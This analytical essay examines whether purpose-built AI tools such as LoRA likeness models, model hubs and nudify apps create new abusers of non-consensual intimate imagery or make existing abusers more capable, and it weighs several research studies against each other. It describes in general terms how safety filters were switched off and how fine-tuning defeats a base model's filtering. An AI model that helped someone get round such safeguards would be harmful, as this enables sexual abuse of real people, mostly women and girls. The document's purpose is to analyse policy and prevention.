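# Purpose-built AI tools and the number of people who misuse AI

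## From a general model to a single-purpose tool

An image-generating AI model produces a new picture from a written description, an existing picture, or both. The best-known models are general, so the same one can make a cathedral, a cartoon dog or a plausible photograph of a stranger. Examples are Stable Diffusion, Flux and Wan (which makes video). They are called base models because other people build narrower tools on top of them. Versions of all three have open weights, which means anyone can download the trained numbers that determine the model's behaviour, run the model on a private computer and change it without the developer's oversight.

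Hobbyists and small businesses have used that freedom to turn a few general models into a very large number of narrow ones. A derivative model is a base model that someone has trained further for a narrower use. Some derivatives imitate a style of painting, while others reproduce one person's face or specialise in pornography. Nudify apps, which are narrower still, are websites, chat bots and phone apps that turn an ordinary photo of a real person into a sexual image. Sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent are usually called non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) class AI-generated NCII as image-based sexual abuse that disproportionately affects women and girls.

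Such tools could add to the abuse by bringing in people who would otherwise never have abused anyone, or by letting existing abusers do more. Both can happen at once, so the dispute is about how much each contributes, which affects what is worth doing in response. Making the tools harder to find and use will prevent a good deal of the added harm if most of it comes from newcomers, but much less if most of it comes from a committed few, who can quickly get round the obstacles.

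Faked sexual pictures are much older than these tools. Photoshop and similar programs let a practised user join one person's face to another's body. In November 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum for software that put the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) traces the word "deepfake" to that user. The Next Web noted at the time that anyone with a working knowledge of machine learning could do the same with open-source code. By January 2018 a desktop program, FakeApp, let people do it without installing programming tools, though it was still far beyond the reach of all but a few web users, according to Reason's *FakeApp*. DeepNude, the first undressing app to attract wide attention, appeared on 23 June 2019. Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* reported that it needed no technical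 expertise and took about 30 seconds per image, compared with hours or days for a face-swapped video. Its results were passable with a sharp, well-lit photo and poor with many others. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the methods available before 2022 generally fell short on ease, speed, flexibility or realism. On 22 August 2022 Stability AI released the code and weights of Stable Diffusion, which could run on most recent consumer hardware, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022).

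### One chain, from release to upload

Getting from a base model to a finished image of a real person involves several people, and the skill they need varies greatly from one to the next.

A single-purpose tool starts with a base model that a developer trains and releases. Training requires a research team, an enormous collection of pictures and more computing than a private person can afford, but the developer can release the finished model just by uploading it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) distinguishes closed models, whose developers mediate every use through their own website or programming interface, from open models, which people can download, run and modify unobserved. Stability AI attached conditions to Stable Diffusion, including a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual pictures. Kamachee and colleagues judge that these offered no substantial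 barrier, since a developer cannot enforce terms on copies it cannot see and users could switch the filter off. They contrast this with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had announced four months earlier and kept on its own servers, where it could block prompts and suspend accounts. Researchers still got some sexual content out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful use of it at scale against particular people.

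Keeping a model closed does not always prevent misuse, though. Kamachee and colleagues report that Grok, the closed system from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the peak of a wave of misuse that began in late December 2025. An open release removes the developer's power to step in afterwards, but a developer who keeps that power may not use it.

The second person in the chain, a hobbyist who trains a derivative, needs far less than the first. Other people have written the training software and tutorials, and Hawkins and colleagues found that a consumer-grade computer and a small set of photographs were enough to teach a model one person's likeness. The hobbyist has to choose pictures, follow instructions and judge whether the output looks right, but doesn't need to understand how the model works. Kamachee and colleagues recount that, from September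 2022, techniques for personalising a model from a handful of reference pictures extended the possible targets from celebrities to anyone with a few photos online.

The next step in the chain is the model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Civitai where users upload and download models. Running a hub takes the ordinary skills of running a large website, while uploading to one takes only an account. The hub provides storage, search, tags and sample pictures, so a derivative that someone made in one evening can reach thousands of strangers. To use it, a downloader still has to find the base model it belongs to, install software that runs both, and own or rent a suitable graphics processor. Volunteers have made this easier too, with graphical interfaces and ready-made settings. Some downloaders alter the file again and upload the result, so this step can repeat many times before a file moves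 further along the chain.

The app operator removes the remaining obstacles for the user. An operator needs to know how to build a web page, rent computers with graphics processors, connect a payment service and attract visitors, but doesn't necessarily have to train a model, because someone else may have already trained a suitable one. An early example was an undressing bot on the messaging service Telegram, which Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) described as an evolution of DeepNude. Users sent a photo from a phone and got a processed picture back. Rappler explained in its account of the Sensity findings that all the computation ran on the operator's machines, so users no longer needed a graphics processor.

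The customer comes last and needs a photo and, if the service charges, a way to pay. The only skill required is attaching a file to a message.

The customer also has to learn that the app exists, and Ding and colleagues cover this part of the system as fully as the models. They sort the technologies behind AI-generated NCII into 11 categories. Three are training datasets, models and interfaces. The others include search engines, advertising platforms, app stores, forums where experienced users help beginners, hosting and sign-in providers, and payment processors. Nudify apps advertise on mainstream social media and reward customers who post referral links, so a person can come across one without looking for it.

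The evidence is weakest for the link between specialised models and undressing apps. Kamachee and colleagues depict specialised variants of open models as powering these apps, which is a reasonable inference from what the apps can do. But the apps seldom disclose which models they use, and Ding and colleagues say they know of no study connecting particular nudify apps to particular models. An operator could use an unmodified base model, a derivative from a hub, a privately trained model, or a company's closed model through an interface with weak controls. Nobody can currently look up how much a particular open release contributed to a particular app's output.

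DeepNude had a much shorter chain. In 2017, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published an open-source image-translation method called pix2pix. An anonymous programmer, who gave Vice the name Alberto, trained it on more than 10,000 nude photos of women and offered the result through a website. He was hobbyist, distributor and operator at once. Now different people can fill these roles. Someone who can train a model but not sell it uploads it to a hub, where a seller who can't train one downloads it. Fewer people need the full set of skills, and everyone further down the chain can reuse work that has already been done.

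The tools at the two ends of this chain are also narrow in different ways. A derivative model that reproduces one woman's face is limited to that person. Someone has to collect her pictures and spend time on training before it produces the first image, though further images then take almost no effort. A nudify app is limited to one task but works on anyone, and each new target requires only one upload. An abuser fixated on a single person might well prefer the derivative model, but only the app is quick enough for somebody acting on a passing impulse about a classmate.

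### Why the files are so small

Most derivatives that reproduce a particular person are LoRAs, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) devised the method at Microsoft for language models, describing it in *LoRA*, and image-model users later adopted it. Its simple arithmetic explains much of why the hubs hold so many derivatives.

A neural network consists largely of layers that multiply a list of numbers by a grid of numbers, the weight matrix *W*. Conventional further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts every entry in every grid and yields a new model as large as the old one. LoRA leaves *W* exactly as it was and learns a correction to add to it:

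W′ = W + BA

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so *BA* can be added to *W* entry by entry. The number *r* is the rank, and whoever trains the file picks it. A small rank makes a small file, because the file stores only *B* and *A*, and the user's computer multiplies them.

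A 3,072 by 3,072 matrix has 9,437,184 entries. A rank-16 LoRA for that matrix needs 3,072 × 16 numbers for *B* and 16 × 3,072 for *A*, a total of 98,304, or about 1% of the original (exactly 1/96). At two bytes per number, the full matrix occupies about 19 megabytes and the LoRA about 0.2 megabytes. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general rule that a LoRA's size is the rank multiplied by the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs, while the full matrix's size is the product of the two. The saving therefore grows with the size of the model.

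The correction can change all nine million entries, but not independently, because every row of *BA* is a mixture of the same 16 rows of *A*. Hu and colleagues expected that this would seldom matter, because the change a model needs to learn a new task is far simpler than the model itself. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. Their experiments used text, so they aren't proof by themselves that the method works for faces. The practical evidence for faces comes from the hubs. When Hawkins and colleagues counted the models under Civitai's "Celebrity" tag, about 80% carried the LoRA label.

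LoRA reduces the memory and time needed for training, though by much less than 99%. Common training methods keep two running averages for each number they adjust, and for a large model these averages take up more memory than the model itself. With LoRA, the computer keeps them only for *A* and *B*, but it must still hold the base model in memory and use it in the calculations. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues report that the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and that training ran about 25% faster. For an image model, which is much smaller, a similar percentage cut in memory can determine whether training is possible on a home computer.

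The larger saving is in storage and sharing. In the same GPT-3 trial, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, a factor of about 10,000. The ratio is much better than one in 96 because the rank was only 4, the matrices were four times as wide, and the team adapted only some of them. A hundred specialised versions would fill 35 terabytes as complete models, but only about 354 gigabytes as one base model and a hundred LoRAs. A user who already has the base model can download LoRAs from a hub about as easily as songs.

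The files also combine by addition. To switch tasks, a program subtracts one *BA* and adds another, which Hu and colleagues describe as a quick operation with very little memory overhead. To use two LoRAs together it can add both:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

One LoRA might hold a person's likeness and another a visual style, and their makers may not know of each other. The two can interfere when combined, because both change the same model weights. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats mixing several LoRAs as a separate branch of research, which suggests that simply adding them together does not always work well enough. Still, combination creates a problem for any hub that reviews uploads one at a time, because a file that looks harmless alone may be harmful when combined with another.

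A LoRA works only with a base model, because the product *BA* is a correction to a particular weight matrix *W*. A LoRA trained for one base model will generally fail on an unrelated one. Every LoRA on a hub therefore depends on someone's earlier decision to release the base model's weights.

### People, attempts, success, severity

A common set of terms helps in comparing a shared LoRA with a nudify app, or either with Photoshop. The total harm from a tool can be split into four factors:

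harm = people × attempts per person × chance of success × severity

"People" means those who try to make an abusive image in a given period. "Chance of success" is the share of attempts that yield an image good enough for the maker's purpose, and "severity" is the average harm per successful image. A tool has a participation effect if it changes the number of people. It has a capability effect if it changes any of the other three factors, so that each abuser makes more attempts, succeeds more often or causes more harm per successful image.

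With the factors defined this way, the equation is true by definition, just as a shop's revenue equals customers times spending per customer, so it predicts nothing. It is useful because it requires anyone who claims there is "more abuse" to specify which number went up. Severity is the hardest factor to quantify because it has no natural unit. In a tally of images, one that stays on a single phone counts the same as one used for extortion or public shaming, which Sensity raised as risks of the Telegram bot.

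The following figures are invented. Suppose that making a convincing fake image takes skill, and that 100 people with that skill make 50 each. Then suppose a simple app attracts 5,000 casual users who make 3 each.

| Invented case | People | Images per person | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled makers only | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Casual users of an app | 5,000 | 3 | 15,000 |
| The same skilled makers with a faster tool | 100 | 150 | 15,000 |

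Between the first row and the second, the number of people rises fiftyfold but the number of images only threefold, because the typical newcomer makes few. The third row has the same number of images as the second, but no newcomers. Counting images therefore cannot separate a participation effect from a capability effect, and most figures in newspapers are counts of images or visits.

Averages mislead in another way. In reality, the skilled makers would probably carry on alongside the casual ones, giving 5,100 people and 20,000 images. Images per person would then fall from 50 to just under 4, even though the original makers had not slowed down and might have sped up. Measuring a capability effect requires data on individuals over time, to show whether people who would have taken part anyway do more than before.

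The example also assumes that every attempt works and that every image does equal harm. If the skilled makers succeed nine times in ten and the casual users, with a crude app, succeed three times in ten, each group produces 4,500 usable images and the threefold difference disappears. Better base models would bring it back by raising the casual users' success rate. The harm per image could be greater in either group. A practised abuser may be more inclined to publish images or make threats, while a schoolboy's clumsy fake may spread among the schoolmates whose opinion the girl in it cannot escape.

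What decides the number of people? A simple rule is that a person takes part when

benefit > moral reluctance + expected punishment + friction

where all four are as that person sees them. Benefit covers whatever the person wants from the image, whether sexual interest, revenge, money or standing among friends. Expected punishment is the perceived chance of getting caught multiplied by how bad the consequences would be. Friction is the time, skill, money, searching and risk (of a scam or a virus, for instance) that somebody must accept before using the tool.

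Nobody does this sum consciously, least of all impulsive people. But the rule implies that reducing friction adds only people whom friction was holding back. Someone with strong scruples won't use the app however easy it is. The number of new users therefore depends on how many people were only just deterred by the friction, which can't be inferred from the tool's convenience.

Some friction also occurs only once, when a person learns the software or finds a site that works, while the rest recurs with each image. Reducing the initial effort mainly increases the number of users, while reducing the effort per image mainly increases how many images each user makes. The second change helps committed abusers most because they make the most images. DeepNude reduced both kinds of effort, since it required no skill and took half a minute per picture. Someone who downloads a likeness LoRA that another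 person has trained and uploaded skips the preparation for that one target, and can then make any number of images with little effort.

Within a few days, DeepNude's creator went from arguing about the app's capability to arguing about its number of users. He first told Vice that anyone could get the same result from Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials, so for someone with bad intentions the app "doesn't change much". For a determined person, that was roughly right. When he withdrew the app, he said in an announcement reproduced in CNN's *A terrifying app for making any woman appear naked was killed off* (2019) that with 500,000 users, the probability of misuse was too high. The software had not changed in between, but he had seen how many people wanted it, and a few hours of tutorials is the sort of effort that stops someone who is merely curious.

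Research on digital piracy suggests that small obstacles can have sizeable effects. Kamachee and colleagues cite work that concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though the pirated copies stayed online. They expect friction to matter at least as much for NCII, since many perpetrators are minors with little technical skill. The comparison supports the general point that casual users give up early, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague has no legal alternative and must either give up or keep looking.

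### Two meanings of growing demand

Reports on nudify apps often describe growing demand, which can mean two things. People's desire to use the apps may be unchanged, but more of them do so because it has become easier. Or more people may want to use the apps because advertising, other people's example or their own habit has raised the benefit they expect or reduced their reluctance. Economists would call the first a movement along the demand curve and the second a shift of the curve.

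In another example with invented numbers, two men each put the benefit of a fake image at 10 and the expected punishment at 1. The first has a moral reluctance of 4, so he will act if friction is below 5. The second has a reluctance of 12 and would not act even if the tool were free and instant. Photo editing has a friction of 20, so neither man acts. When an app cuts the friction to 1, only the first man acts. Then the second sees the app advertised between holiday pictures and hears classmates joke about it. His reluctance falls to 6, so he acts too.

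A chart of monthly users would not distinguish the two men. If the app closed and the old friction of 20 returned, both would stop. The first would be back where he began, but the second would still have his lowered reluctance and be ready to use the next easy tool. This worry underlies the argument by Kamachee and colleagues that safeguards help to prevent normalisation by keeping harmful applications marginal. An advertisement can therefore affect both sides of the rule at once. It lowers friction by telling people where the tool is, and its presence on a mainstream platform suggests that using the tool is ordinary.

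DeepNude shows how hard it is to separate people who already wanted such a tool from people who got the idea by hearing about it. The site was a few days old when Motherboard, Vice's technology section, published a critical article about it. By DeepNude's own figures, it had 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users in June 2019, and Ajder and colleagues think most of this activity came within 24 hours of the coverage. Neither the software nor its price had changed. Some visitors may have wanted such a tool for years and only now learned where to find it. Others may never have thought of it until they read the article. Some meant no harm, including a CNN reporter who clicked on a sample picture. The traffic figures fit any mixture of these three groups, and working out their sizes would require knowing what the visitors had been looking for before the article appeared.

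## Four views of what purpose-built tools do

DeepNude's traffic figures fit several explanations, as does much of what researchers have since learned about such tools. Some people stress the packaging that makes a tool easy to use, and others the base model underneath it. Some point to a demand older than AI, and still others to the services that lead customers to the tool. Hardly anyone holds only one of these views, but they imply different answers on whether the tools create new abusers or make existing ones more capable.

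### Packaging creates abusers

Most people who would upload a photo to a one-click tool would never assemble the tool themselves. If this is true, whoever assembles it increases the number of abusers, and the harm comes mainly from more people taking part in the abuse.

Hawkins and colleagues report that, according to tutorials and uploaders' descriptions, teaching a model one person's likeness took as few as 20 images, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and about 15 minutes. By the end of 2024, users had downloaded celebrity models from Civitai almost 15 million times, and fewer than 3,000 accounts had uploaded those models. A few people therefore did the preparatory work for many more, though the number of downloaders is unclear because one person can download dozens of models. Hawkins and colleagues made no images themselves and could not see what downloaders made. They also acknowledge that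 people already wanted such pictures when Photoshop was the way to make them.

An experiment with older tools gives some idea of how many people give up or fail without a packaged tool. Greenstadt and Dolan-Gavitt (2023), in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, asked people with advanced computer skills to make a video of someone saying a set sentence. Of 39 who had to find their own software within a time limit, nine (23.1%) produced a complete fake with sound and picture. Of 29 who received specified tools, 17 (58.6%) fitted the speech to the video. The study measured success slightly differently for the two groups, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

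However, all the participants had agreed to try. The experiment is therefore evidence about how likely willing people are to succeed, while testing the packaging view requires evidence about people who would not have tried at all. The experiment still supports that view indirectly, because if three in four skilled volunteers failed at a task they had been given, a merely curious person would probably have stopped much sooner.

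The fullest testimony comes from 43 specialists in trust and safety, the work of protecting people from harm online, in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026). The research team, most of whom work at Google, held five six-hour workshops at Google offices between March 2024 and January 2025, one each on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Each workshop had eight to ten participants from companies, universities and civil society, whose backgrounds included law enforcement and journalism. They wrote cards about memorable experiences with generative AI, attended a short lesson on it, and wrote more cards about changes they expected within two years. They then discussed how attackers might use AI and finished by writing an optimistic story about defending against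 them. The researchers looked for themes in the transcripts, cards and stories.

Participants in all five fields said that generative AI had lowered the barrier to causing harm. A specialist in harassment said that faking a picture no longer takes Photoshop, expertise or time. Others mentioned nudify apps and teenagers' use of them. One participant in the scams workshop imagined people who had never been fraudsters seeing how easy it had become and thinking, "Why don't I just do it?" This is exactly the packaging view, but the speaker was speculating rather than describing a case.

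Participants in the harassment workshop also thought the range of victims had widened from celebrities to include teachers and schoolchildren, since anyone with a photo online could now become a target. A child-safety specialist expected platforms to respond quickly to a famous victim but probably not to an unknown one.

Participants in the same workshops said at least as much about capability. Someone running a romance scam used to message a few people by hand and can now supervise chatbots from a dashboard. A single prompt can produce disinformation in ten languages, which once required separate translators. A child-safety specialist described offenders working together to fine-tune models and exchanging technical tips, which helps an already committed group become more capable. Another said that the amount of material reaching hotlines sometimes grew by a couple of hundred per cent a year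 while the hotlines' resources did not grow. That increase could come from more offenders or from the same offenders producing more material.

Expectations varied by field. Child-safety teams rely heavily on matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known images, and an endless supply of new images defeats that method. The elections group expected a smaller effect because there was already more false material than anyone could handle. Participants in every field also saw ways the tools could help defenders, such as sorting reports, speeding up investigations and sparing moderators the worst images.

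Kelley and colleagues warn that one group per field does not represent the profession and that the workshop format may have influenced what people said. Specialists also see only the cases that reach them, so they can say that cases are rising and that the people involved seem less skilled, but not how many of those people would have abused someone anyway. The strongest evidence against the packaging view would be a good survey showing that most nudify-app users had previously made or commissioned sexual fakes by harder means.

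### The base model decides

A hobbyist who trains a model to draw one woman's face relies on its existing ability to draw bodies, skin and light. If the developer trained the model on pornography, it can already produce that too; otherwise, someone has to add the ability. People who emphasise the base model therefore place much of the responsibility on the few organisations able to train one.

Kamachee and colleagues make this case for video. They conclude that developers who train photorealistic video models without effective filtering, leave out lasting safeguards and then release the weights "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm". Part of their evidence is that a few models account for most of the sexual results they found. They searched ordinary and sexual forums for ten popular families of open-weight video models and counted the results for each. On Reddit, Wan 2.x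 and Stable Video Diffusion accounted for about 86% of the results on the sexual forums but only 40% on the ordinary ones. On Civitai and an archive of its models, Wan had 62% of the sexual results and 41% of the non-sexual results. These counts cover sexual material in general, much of which may not show real people, so Kamachee and colleagues have to assume that NCII follows the same pattern.

They argue that developers could have done more before release. Developers can filter sexual material out of the training data. People used Stability AI's one filtered generation of Stable Diffusion for sexual content far less than the versions before and after it. Developers can also suppress an ability after training (unlearning), and one such method withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images. They can attempt harmful fine-tuning in-house before release, or open access in stages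 and watch what people do, but none of the ten developers reported doing either. Alibaba's technical report on Wan 2.1 has one sentence on filtering. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers, and one sent a brief reply.

That is a poor record, but the available methods are also immature. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems and describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited. Kamachee and colleagues concede that most current unlearning methods are brittle, that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to make sexual images, and that derivative models, more than the originals, are a major contributor to misuse.

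After these concessions, the argument is about effort. A careful developer can make a sexual derivative laborious to produce, but not impossible. However, only one person has to do the work. Once a skilled hobbyist has retrained a filtered model and uploaded the result, everybody else can download it as easily as if the developer had never filtered anything. So a barrier at this stage works well only if it deters nearly everyone capable of crossing it, or if what they produce is noticeably worse.

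A second objection, which Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, is that one careful developer achieves little while other developers' models remain in circulation. They point in reply to casual users who give up easily, and they also argue that early choices last. The image collection LAION-5B appeared in March 2022, researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then developers had trained widely used models on the original, and people still use those models. The example shows that a careless early decision is hard to undo, but it also supports the objection, because anyone disappointed by a well-guarded new model can return to an old one.

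The strongest evidence against this view would be a capable, thoroughly filtered base model that had as many users as an unfiltered rival after hobbyists spent only weeks restoring its full ability to produce sexual content. If that happened repeatedly, the developer's choices would matter much less than Kamachee and colleagues suppose.

### Demand finds a tool

According to the demand view, people who want to make sexual fakes use the best tool they can get, and if it disappears they use the next best. A new tool's user count then exaggerates the harm it does, because many of its users have only switched from another tool. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2009 news report of criminal charges as evidence that people have long used Photoshop to make sexual fakes. It also notes that the Telegram undressing bot had made more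 than 100,000 images with older techniques.

The fair measure would be marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step framework for open models, drawing on threat modeling in computer security. NCII is one of their two worked examples.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Kapoor and colleagues on NCII |
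|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with which resources | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Photoshop, face-swapping and the Telegram bot already produced such images |
| Existing defences | What holds it back now | Little stops people making images on home computers; platforms can slow their spread |
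| Marginal risk | What open models add | Fine-tuned models can depict specific people and are much easier for non-experts than Photoshop |
| Ease of defence | Whether society can adapt | Containing the base models is generally not feasible; a crackdown on tailored models is |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Old models will stay in misuse, and users may move to small or encrypted platforms |

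The fourth step depends on whether an analyst compares an open release with the world as it is or with a closed release of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues insist that the second comparison should account for how well the closed model's safeguards actually work, since users sometimes defeat them.

They then scored seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in all but one, a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. One of the incomplete studies, on bioweapons, had not compared what a language model would reveal with what anyone could find online. An incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but it cannot by itself establish that open models have made things worse. In their other worked example, automated searching for software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk to be low. That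 was in February 2024, and models have improved greatly since, so the example is now more useful for illustrating the method than for judging the danger.

They reached the opposite conclusion about NCII, writing that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" and had already led to clear harm. People often invoke marginal risk to argue that fears about open models are exaggerated, but this finding against open models came from the researchers who set out the method. Their reasoning is close to the packaging view. They thought the difference from Photoshop was that people without expertise could use a fine-tuned model once somebody had made it available.

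They called the analysis preliminary. It relies on reported incidents and does not estimate how many users would otherwise have used another tool. They noticed the same gap in a 2023 study of undressing services by the research company Graphika, which linked the services' growth to open models but did not compare those models with closed ones or Photoshop. The analysis therefore gives little support to the strict version of the demand view, in which new tools merely replace old ones, though nobody had measured how far wrong that view was.

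Marginal risk has since become the usual standard for open releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus in favour of it and adds that a release could lower a risk as well as raise it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still fail to assess marginal risk systematically. It also warns that an assessment on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. This is a serious limitation for image models, since the tools that most worried Kapoor and colleagues did not exist when the base models came out.

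Another weakness is that small increases can add up over successive releases. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new open model lets people make 10% more usable fakes than the best model before it. An analyst who compares each release only with its predecessor will call every increase minor, yet after ten releases the total will be about 2.6 times its starting level. Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, so an analyst can avoid this problem by choosing an earlier one. They also say that the framework alone cannot determine whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits of openness or cover unforeseen risks.

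The strongest evidence against the demand view would be a lasting fall in abuse across all tools after one popular tool disappeared. The view already predicts a fall in that tool's own traffic, so such a fall wouldn't count against it.

### Distribution brings the users

Ding and colleagues trace what else is needed before a file on a hard disk can have millions of customers. They drew on more than a hundred sources to map their 11 kinds of technology onto five roles.

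| Role | Technologies | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative models; interfaces, including nudify apps | The ability to make the image |
| Distribution | Distribution channels, such as social media and dedicated websites | Places to post and view it |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake-making communities; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | Ways for people to find tools and learn to use them |
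| Infrastructure | Developer platforms, including model hubs; critical services such as hosting and sign-in | Storage and the means to stay online |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | Income for the operators |

Most of the companies in the lower three rows run ordinary businesses and make no sexual images, but they can still determine whether a tool stays obscure or becomes popular. The independent researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures. When she searched for a name with the word "deepfake", 99.69% of the searches returned a deepfake-pornography site on the first page. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could edit a photo of a woman to show her naked or in minimal clothing. People had downloaded the apps 705 million times in total, though that includes downloads for other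 purposes.

The map helps to explain why single fixes fall short. During the wave of misuse of Grok, the chatbot both generated sexualised images and posted them directly in replies on the social network X. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through the chatbot to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and phone app. There was also pressure from another part of the map. NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store.

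Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 American states and found only five that explicitly target technology companies. The great majority target individuals who make, request or share the images. The five deal with platforms that carry the images or with the tools that make them. None of the five is aimed at search engines, advertising, app stores or payment firms, and neither is the federal Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours.

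The map is limited evidence that distribution is the main cause. Ding and colleagues included a technology when several sources documented its part in the abuse, but they did not estimate how many users it brings in. They also did not rank the five roles, so anyone who puts distribution first goes further than they do. They say that researchers have yet to study important links between the technologies, or the knock-on effects of acting against one of them.

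Discovery services also differ in whether they reach people who already want an undressing app. Somebody who searches for one already does, and the search engine saves them time, while somebody who sees an advertisement may never have considered it. Evidence about search is therefore compatible with the demand view, while evidence about advertising points more towards new abusers. However, advertisers try to reach people who are likely to respond, so high traffic after a campaign partly reflects existing interest.

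The strongest evidence against the distribution view would be an app that kept gaining new users at the same rate by word of mouth after losing its advertising, search listings and app-store page.

### Where the views meet and where they part

The views are more compatible than they sound, because each concerns a different stage of making an image, and the shares of people who get through each stage multiply. In another invented example, 100,000 people are willing to make a sexual fake. Of these, 20% hear of a suitable tool, half of those complete the steps, and 40% of that group get a usable result, which makes 4,000 people. That number would fall to 2,000 if advertising rules halved the share who hear of a tool, or if better-guarded base models halved the share who get a usable result. The regulator and the developer could each truthfully attribute half the abuse to their own stage, yet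 doing both would leave 1,000 people, not zero. It therefore makes little sense to divide the blame among packaging, models and distribution as if the shares had to add up to 100%.

The researchers overlap too. Michelle Ding co-wrote both the map of technologies and the paper by Kamachee and colleagues, which faults model hubs as well as developers. Stella Biderman co-wrote the Kamachee paper and the marginal-risk framework. Kapoor and colleagues support a crackdown on tailored models, which would also follow from the packaging view.

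The views differ on how much a derivative adds to its base model. If the base model matters most, a well-filtered model should continue to have few derivatives or poor ones, and most of what a derivative can do should be traceable to its parent. Kapoor and colleagues instead attribute much of the added risk to the fine-tuned model, because it depicts a particular person and someone else has already done the work of making it.

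It is hard to settle whether the users are new, because "new" can refer to behaviour or to desire. Suppose a man had wanted a fake nude of a colleague for years and made his first when an app appeared. His case would confirm the claim that demand came first, but he would also be an additional abuser and his colleague an additional victim. Showing that the tool added no abusers would therefore require evidence that its users had already made or commissioned such images, not just that they had wanted them.

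The views differ most clearly on what happens when a tool is shut down. If the tool had 1,000 users and 90% of them switch to another, there are 100 fewer abusers. If 30% switch, there are 700 fewer. The demand view implies a switching rate near 90%, and the packaging and distribution views imply one nearer 30%. After Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, but this doesn't show how many of the former downloaders followed.

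It is also uncertain whether any of this applies outside sexual images. Ready-made tools should bring in the most newcomers where making the content was the hard part, as it was with convincing fake nudes. In Kelley and colleagues' workshops, the scams group expected many more scammers, while the elections group thought older problems, such as existing propaganda, would continue to dominate. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about influence campaigns, in which running the accounts and getting past moderators probably costs far more than writing the posts. A tool that writes posts for free would remove only a small part of a campaign's total cost.

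## What a derivative adds to its base model

A derivative has a capability effect only if it lets people do something its base model could not do, or did badly. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of screening files for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), says a LoRA can specialise an image model to a subject, a style, an identity or a type of content. For sexual fakes, a more useful list of what a derivative can add is a person's likeness, a type of content the base model lacked, better quality, and convenience.

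These additions affect different factors of harm. Adding a person's likeness raises the chance of success against that person, perhaps from near zero, while adding content the base model lacked raises it against everyone. Better quality may also increase severity, since a convincing fake can do more damage. Convenience mainly increases the number of attempts and the number of people who make them.

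What a derivative adds depends on what its base model can already do. The original Stable Diffusion could produce nudity from simple prompts but was poor at depicting particular people, so hobbyists mostly had to add the faces. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed links shared on the message board 4chan and found 1,451 models whose publishers described them as sexual. Of these, 864 (59.6%) were LoRAs that each depicted one particular person. The rest added a type of scene or a group of people with certain features.

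The ideal test of whether a derivative adds capability would be to run the same prompts through the base model with and without it and count the usable results. Almost no one has done this for sexual content. Most of the evidence shows only which base models people choose to adapt, which is a less direct measure of what the adaptations add.

### Which video models people adapt

Kamachee and colleagues produced the fullest counts of this kind. They began with ten families of general-purpose video models on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They then looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, most of which offered no way to count results. They settled on six Reddit forums (three ordinary and three sexual), Civitai, and an archive of Civitai's models.

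Kamachee and colleagues counted the Reddit search results for each model's name. On Civitai and the archive, they counted models with the site's sexual-content filter off and then on, and took the difference as the number of sexual models. Each family's share is its percentage of the results for all the families counted. The researchers also read the developers' technical reports and licences for five kinds of safeguard: filtering of training data, training to suppress sexual content, tests for sexual content, staged release, and licence terms on NCII.

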